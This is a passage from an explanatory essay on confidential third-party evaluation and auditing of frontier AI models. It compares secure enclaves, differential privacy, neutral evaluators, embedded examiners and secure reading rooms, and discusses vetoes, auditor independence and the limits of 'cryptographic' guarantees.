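|---|---|---|---|
| Stephenson and colleagues | mathematical model | assumed | an imaginary invention |
| Bottazzi and Park | simulation | none | ten test inventions |
| Duddu and He | prototype | Intel and NVIDIA | public datasets |
| Lagzdin and Ramage | deployed | AMD | recordings by one company's users |

*Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) describes a system Google has deployed to study what people record with an app on Pixel phones. The phones of consenting users send encrypted transcripts to an enclave, where a small open Gemma model sorts them into topics such as reminders and business meetings. The enclave releases only the number of transcripts per topic, with enough noise added to give each user differential privacy at ε = 1. Google's analysts can change the prompt freely because the noise protects each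 user whatever the model outputs.

*A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use* (Knop and Liu, 2025) extends this protection to written summaries. The framework applies differential privacy when grouping conversations and choosing keywords, and a language model then writes the summary.

Both methods work because no single user has much effect on the result, but a comparison of two incident files depends entirely on each file. To give A's file the same protection at ε = 1, the enclave would have to randomise its yes-or-no answer so heavily that it would be right only 73% of the time.

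## The trust that remains in people and institutions

Even with a flawless enclave or proof, people would still decide which analyses to run, who sees the results and what to publish. Suppose an evaluator wants to know how often developer A's new model helps users write ransomware. The evaluator has 500 secret requests, and A agrees to a test in a secure enclave.

### The decisions in one test

| Decision | Who makes it | How they could misuse it |
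|---|---|---|
| Which subject to test | the evaluator proposes, A accepts or refuses | A turns down subjects on which it expects to do badly |
| Who writes the code | the evaluator for the scoring, A for running the model | either builds in a bias that the other misses |
| Who reviews the code | each side's engineers, or a reviewer they hire | a careless or bribed reviewer lets a leak through |
| Who checks the enclave's software | each side, or somebody it trusts | a false "all clear" makes the attestation worthless |
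| Who pays for the enclave | whichever side starts it | the payer switches it off |
| Whether the code may run | both sides | either blocks the test |
| Who receives the result | one side or both, as agreed when they submit the code | a sole recipient buries a bad score |
| What becomes public | whoever the contract names | A delays or softens the report |
| Who keeps the logs | whoever the contract names | the keeper deletes abandoned runs |
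| Who settles disputes | a referee or a court | the side that chose the referee gets its way |

Trask and colleagues describe the procedure for the 2026 test of a Google model only up to the enclave's release of the result. The model's owner and the evaluator would need a contract to cover publication, logs and disputes.

Few evaluators have the staff to rebuild an enclave's operating system and compare the measurements. Trask and colleagues suggest delegating the work to an auditor or an independent expert, because one honest person who gets a different measurement can expose a substitution. But somebody has to pay for the work, and nobody will do the check if each participant assumes that another has done it.

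The people with authority to approve a test often can't read its code. *Designing for Secure Enclave Collaboration*, an account by a designer who worked on OpenMined's software, draws on interviews and workshops held between 2021 and 2023 with AI developers, campaign groups, policy advisers and academics. The designer found that collaborations struggled even when the enclave worked as intended, because participants could not tell what its guarantees meant or how it would enforce their rules. One prototype gave lawyers and managers a plain description of each proposed computation, a place to discuss it and a button to vote yes or no. A lawyer using it would still depend on the engineer who wrote the description to describe the computation accurately.

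### Mutual veto

Under a mutual veto, the enclave runs nothing until both sides have approved it. This protects both sides' secrets before the test, but a veto afterwards would let the side being tested suppress a bad score. Both sides should therefore agree on the result's format, recipients and publication date before either knows the result.

Vetoes block more proposals as the group grows. If each of three developers independently approves nine proposals out of ten, all three will approve 73% of them. With six members, the figure falls to 53%. Majority voting would be faster, but then B and C could outvote A on how to use A's own records. A group could require unanimity for any new use of members' data and let a majority decide routine matters such as dates and suppliers.

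The side that pays for the enclave, here A, can also veto a test by switching the machine off. If A stops a test halfway and blames a fault, the evaluator may not be able to tell whether that is true. Drug companies created a similar problem in medicine by publishing only their favourable trials. Since 2005, leading medical journals have refused to publish a trial unless its sponsor registered it before enrolling the first patient. A and the evaluator could likewise announce each test before it starts, and each keep a signed copy of the log. A missing result would then be visible, and A would have to explain it.

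### When the developer dislikes the result

Suppose the evaluator reports that the model helped with 60 of the 500 requests, or 12%. A replies that many of those 60 answers were harmless. A could look up the requests to support its case in an ordinary test, but it can't read them in a double-blind test, so it has to accept the evaluator's scoring or dispute it without evidence.

A referee bound to secrecy could read the disputed answers. If the referee decides that 12 of the 60 were harmless, the rate falls to 48 in 500, or 9.6%. Checking only the answers that A disputes can never raise the rate, so the referee should also read some of the 440 answers that the evaluator marked as safe. If a random quarter of them, 110 answers, includes five harmful ones, there are probably about 20 among all 440. The corrected estimate is then 68 in 500, or 13.6%, which is higher than the original 12%.

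*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends giving companies a structured chance to correct factual errors without letting them influence the conclusions. It would allow the public report to be shortened or redacted, while the full version would go to the company's board and in some cases to regulators. A could ask the evaluator to leave out a prompt that reliably produces ransomware, but could not ask it to leave out the 13.6% figure. According to the paper, developers can currently have substantial influence over the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information, under contracts whose terms the public rarely sees.

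They also want findings to lapse automatically once the assumptions behind them stop holding. If A changes the model a week after the test, somebody has to decide whether the 13.6% still applies. A has an interest in the answer, so the contract should list in advance which changes would invalidate the result.

### Three routes that do not need cryptography

A developer can also let outsiders examine secrets directly and rely on contracts, supervision and locked doors to prevent leaks. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) sorts such access into three levels. At the lowest level, evaluators send prompts and read answers. At the middle level, they get partial access to the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to each token, and may be able to train it further. At the highest level, they get the weights, training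 data and internal documents. More access makes testing more rigorous but also increases the damage a leak could do.

The report comes from the Royal United Services Institute, a British security think tank, which consulted 39 experts, including staff of AI developers. Hurel and colleagues list seven risks of access, including theft of the model, stolen passwords and access that continues after the test ends. They found no agreed minimum level of access for evaluators. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI promises evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources" without defining "sufficient". Google supported the project. The project does not cover access by regulators or the police.

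**A neutral organisation under contract** receives both sides' secrets and runs the test itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, works with developers under voluntary agreements and had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026 (Miami Herald, 2026). In July 2026, NIST launched a programme that tests volunteers' models on hidden data in a closed-off environment, starting with image analysis. The first contract can take months to negotiate, but later tests can reuse its terms. Participants have to trust the organisation's staff, its security and whoever controls its priorities. In 2025, for example, the US government refocused CAISI on national security.

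Hiring an accountant to add the three developers' quarterly figures of 40, 25 and 15 under a confidentiality agreement would cost less than using any protocol in this field. The developers need cryptography only if they can't agree on an accountant or fear that somebody will hack or subpoena the accountant.

**Evaluators who work inside the developer** can follow leads that no approved test would anticipate. They can ask an engineer why a training run stopped early, or read the messages in which staff argued over a release date. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that sustained work with the two government institutes, with daily contact at critical times, uncovered more complex weaknesses than single evaluations did. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, included evaluators inside AI companies among the principles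 he proposed for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

Evaluators who work inside a developer may come to see things as the developer does. American bank regulators have long stationed examiners inside the largest banks, and a 2009 review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that its examiners had been too deferential to the banks. Rotating the evaluators and having someone other than the developer pay them would reduce this risk. A rival developer's employees could not do the job, because they would take what they learned back to their own company.

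A secure physical room lets evaluators read documents or code on a computer with no network connection. Brundage and colleagues suggest using such a room for the most sensitive material and admitting only part of the audit team, under a strict non-disclosure agreement. Every visit needs scheduling and supervision, and the room's owner may be able to see which files the visitors open and infer what they suspect.

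The telecoms company Huawei opened a centre in England in 2010 where security-cleared staff inspected the code in its equipment for British networks. Huawei paid for the centre and employed the staff, and from 2014 a board led by British officials supervised it. In 2018 the board reported that it could not be confident that the code the staff had read was the code running in the networks, because Huawei's build process was too disorganised to check. A reading room for AI models would have the same weakness unless the developer could prove that the model it sells is the one visitors examined.

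| Route | Access | Speed | Whom the participants must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral organisation | whatever the contract allows, often only prompts and answers | slow to negotiate, quick to repeat | the organisation's staff, its security and those who set its priorities |
| Evaluators inside the developer | potentially everything, including staff and unreleased models | slow to vet and hire, then immediate | the evaluators to keep secrets and stay independent, the developer to hide nothing |
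| Secure room | documents and code, perhaps an isolated copy of a model | one visit at a time | the owner not to spy on visitors, the visitors not to pass on what they remember |
| Secure enclave | whatever the approved code can calculate | slow to approve, quick to run | the chip maker, the host and the code reviewers |

An enclave is the best of these options for running thousands of secret questions on a secret model after every update. Two developers who want to find out why their models developed the same fault would do better to hire investigators who can interview both companies' staff.

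### Who hires the auditor

According to Reuters in December 2026, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. The commitments are voluntary, and minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work before they know which standards to apply. Brundage and colleagues argue that audits need a meaningful set of standards and strong incentives to comply with them.

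The companies will also choose their own auditors, an arrangement that has proved dangerous in financial auditing. Arthur Andersen earned about $52 million from Enron in 2000, more than half of it for work other than the audit, and approved accounts that concealed the company's debts. Congress responded by creating a board to inspect auditors of public companies. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, mandatory disclosure of financial ties, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers. They also call for urgent research into ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

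One proposal grades audits on four levels by how little the auditor has to take on trust. The lowest level matches the best current practice. At the highest, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company, but the proposal describes the top two levels as unfeasible for now. Enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs could help auditors reach those levels by letting them check what a machine computed without relying on the company's word. These tools would not help an auditor discover that managers had overruled the safety team.

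### Who is building shared infrastructure

NIST, a public body, and OpenMined, a charity, are among those building tools for confidential AI evaluations. On 27 March 2026, NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) announced joint research into evaluations whose data, models or questions cannot be disclosed. The work will use OpenMined's PySyft software and is meant to inform voluntary standards, including guidance on measuring how much AI helps workers.

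The announcement gives no budget or timetable. Under American law, a federal laboratory can contribute staff and equipment to this type of agreement but can't pay its partner, so OpenMined has to fund its share from elsewhere. Neither organisation appears to have published results from the agreement by early December.

OpenMined credits a multi-year commitment from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, with taking its evaluation software from prototype to the 2026 test. Its early supporters included Google, Microsoft, Twitter, Meta and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Google therefore helped fund the software later used to coordinate a test of its own model.

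The field is small, and the same people are involved in much of the work. Miles Brundage, lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, works at AVERI, which evaluated Google's model, and he co-wrote the technical report on that evaluation. These links do not show that anyone misreported anything, and OpenMined publishes its source code for inspection. However, a regulator that wanted an independent opinion on the method would have to look outside this group.

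Developers are also building enclave systems for their customers. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) reports that OpenAI said in November it was testing a service that processes prompts in enclaves, and that both OpenAI and Anthropic have published papers on the technique. If they adopt it widely, an auditor could use the same enclaves to check whether customers get the model that was tested.

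### Whether the tools shield companies from scrutiny

A company with a veto can choose which questions outside researchers investigate. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes an early use of OpenMined's software at Dailymotion, a French video platform. Outside researchers asked whether Dailymotion's algorithm favoured sexually suggestive videos. The company reviewed their topic and code and let the code run, and the researchers found that the algorithm did not favour such videos. Dailymotion risked little by agreeing, since it could have refused any question if it feared the answer. Beers and Toner acknowledge that the owner could approve or deny every question in every deployment before the paper was published.

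They reply that once these tools let a company answer researchers' questions without exposing users' data or its own secrets, the company can no longer cite those secrets as a conclusive reason to refuse. They want laws to require such access, and point to an American bill that would make social media companies open internal data to researchers vetted by the National Science Foundation. Their employer is the Georgetown centre that supported OpenMined. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to Amodei's earlier call for slower AI development, Karpf (2026) raises the same problem of power. Karpf asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all, and notes that Amodei's company is currently winning the race it wants to slow down.

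The veto does little damage in the case of the developers' incident total, because the public would get no figure without the protocol. It would do much more damage in an investigation of a serious accident. A regulator that accepted an enclave test in which the company could reject questions would be giving up powers that inspectors in other industries routinely have. The law should let the regulator override the company's veto over questions, while the enclave still protects the weights.

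### Whether a narrow test replaces deeper access

A company could also offer a double-blind test instead of a real audit. The test is quick, looks impressive and doesn't let anybody talk to the staff. Brundage and colleagues warn against judging a whole organisation by one component, because harm can come from a model the company uses only internally, or from poor decisions about safety. Nobody could detect either problem from a score of 13.6% on ransomware requests.

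The case for the narrow test is that most evaluators have no deep access to lose. Bucknall and colleagues found that existing methods protect evaluators' secrets especially poorly, so an evaluator with dangerous questions about biological weapons may now have to show them to the developer or leave them out. An enclave lets that evaluator ask more than before. The risk of losing access is greater for evaluators who already work closely with a developer, as the two government institutes do with Anthropic. They should accept an enclave for their secret questions only if the agreement says that it adds to their existing access. Companies rushing to meet the White House's deadline will have a reason to prefer the narrow test.

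### Whether "cryptographic" oversells the guarantee

In the Google test, the participants had to rely on Intel, NVIDIA and Google itself as well as on mathematics. Isaac and colleagues write that Google can "cryptographically verify" that each side's secrets stay private. The encryption and signatures are real, but a signature proves only that whoever holds the key signed the statement. Portnoy and Klosowski (2026) make a related objection in *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group. They contrast AI features that run in enclaves with end-to-end encrypted messaging, whose guarantees are mathematical.

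A recent incident illustrates that a product's label does not guarantee its customers' safety. Miller reports that the security researcher HD Moore planted fake secrets in prompts to AI providers and watched for anyone who tried to use them. OpenRouter, a service that distributes requests among many providers, then disconnected three providers. One was apparently Phala, which processes prompts only in enclaves. Three cases are a tiny sample, and the disconnection does not prove that anyone broke an enclave, since a prompt can also leak from software it passes through on the way.

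The overselling is mostly in the announcement, since the body of the technical report is more careful. An accurate description would name the companies that could break the guarantee. Evaluators can also use Moore's method of putting a few fake passwords or unused web addresses among their 500 requests. A visit to one of the addresses would reveal a leak, but a lack of visits would be weaker evidence that nothing leaked, because a developer could secretly train on the questions without visiting the addresses.

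### Whether confidentiality is enough

*Protecting the 'Privacy' in Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Murphy and Shrishak, 2026), a report by researchers at Maynooth University and the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, examines two abandoned projects. One is Apple's plan to match photos on iPhones against fingerprints of child abuse images. Apple's head of user privacy concluded in 2023 that the company could not carry it out without endangering users' security and privacy. The other is Google's Privacy Sandbox, which included a system that told advertisers which topics a person seemed interested in, based on their browsing in Chrome. It reduced the need for tracking cookies but still predicted people's behaviour to target them. Google retired the project after several years because too few advertising companies adopted it.

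Murphy and Shrishak argue that both projects reduced privacy to confidentiality. They write that the usual threat models treat powerful platforms and governments as trusted, and that the tools can make a use of data acceptable when the law or customers would otherwise have prevented it. They chose the two cases to illustrate the risks, so the cases do not show how often such projects go wrong.

The objection is strongest against matching lists of suspect accounts. Suppose a journalist researching ransomware appears on both A's and B's lists. Private set intersection works as designed, revealing the match and hiding every other customer, and both companies close the journalist's accounts. The journalist doesn't know why and has nobody to appeal to. A government could also press the companies to add its critics. The companies can reply that exchanging whole lists would expose far more people,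 but their lawyers might never have allowed it. The companies would need to notify customers, offer an appeal to someone outside the companies, and give users' representatives a vote on any new use of the lists.

This objection matters less for secret tests of a model, which involve little personal data. Murphy and Shrishak's warning about concentrated power still applies, because they expect that only a few large companies will be able to run such tools at scale.
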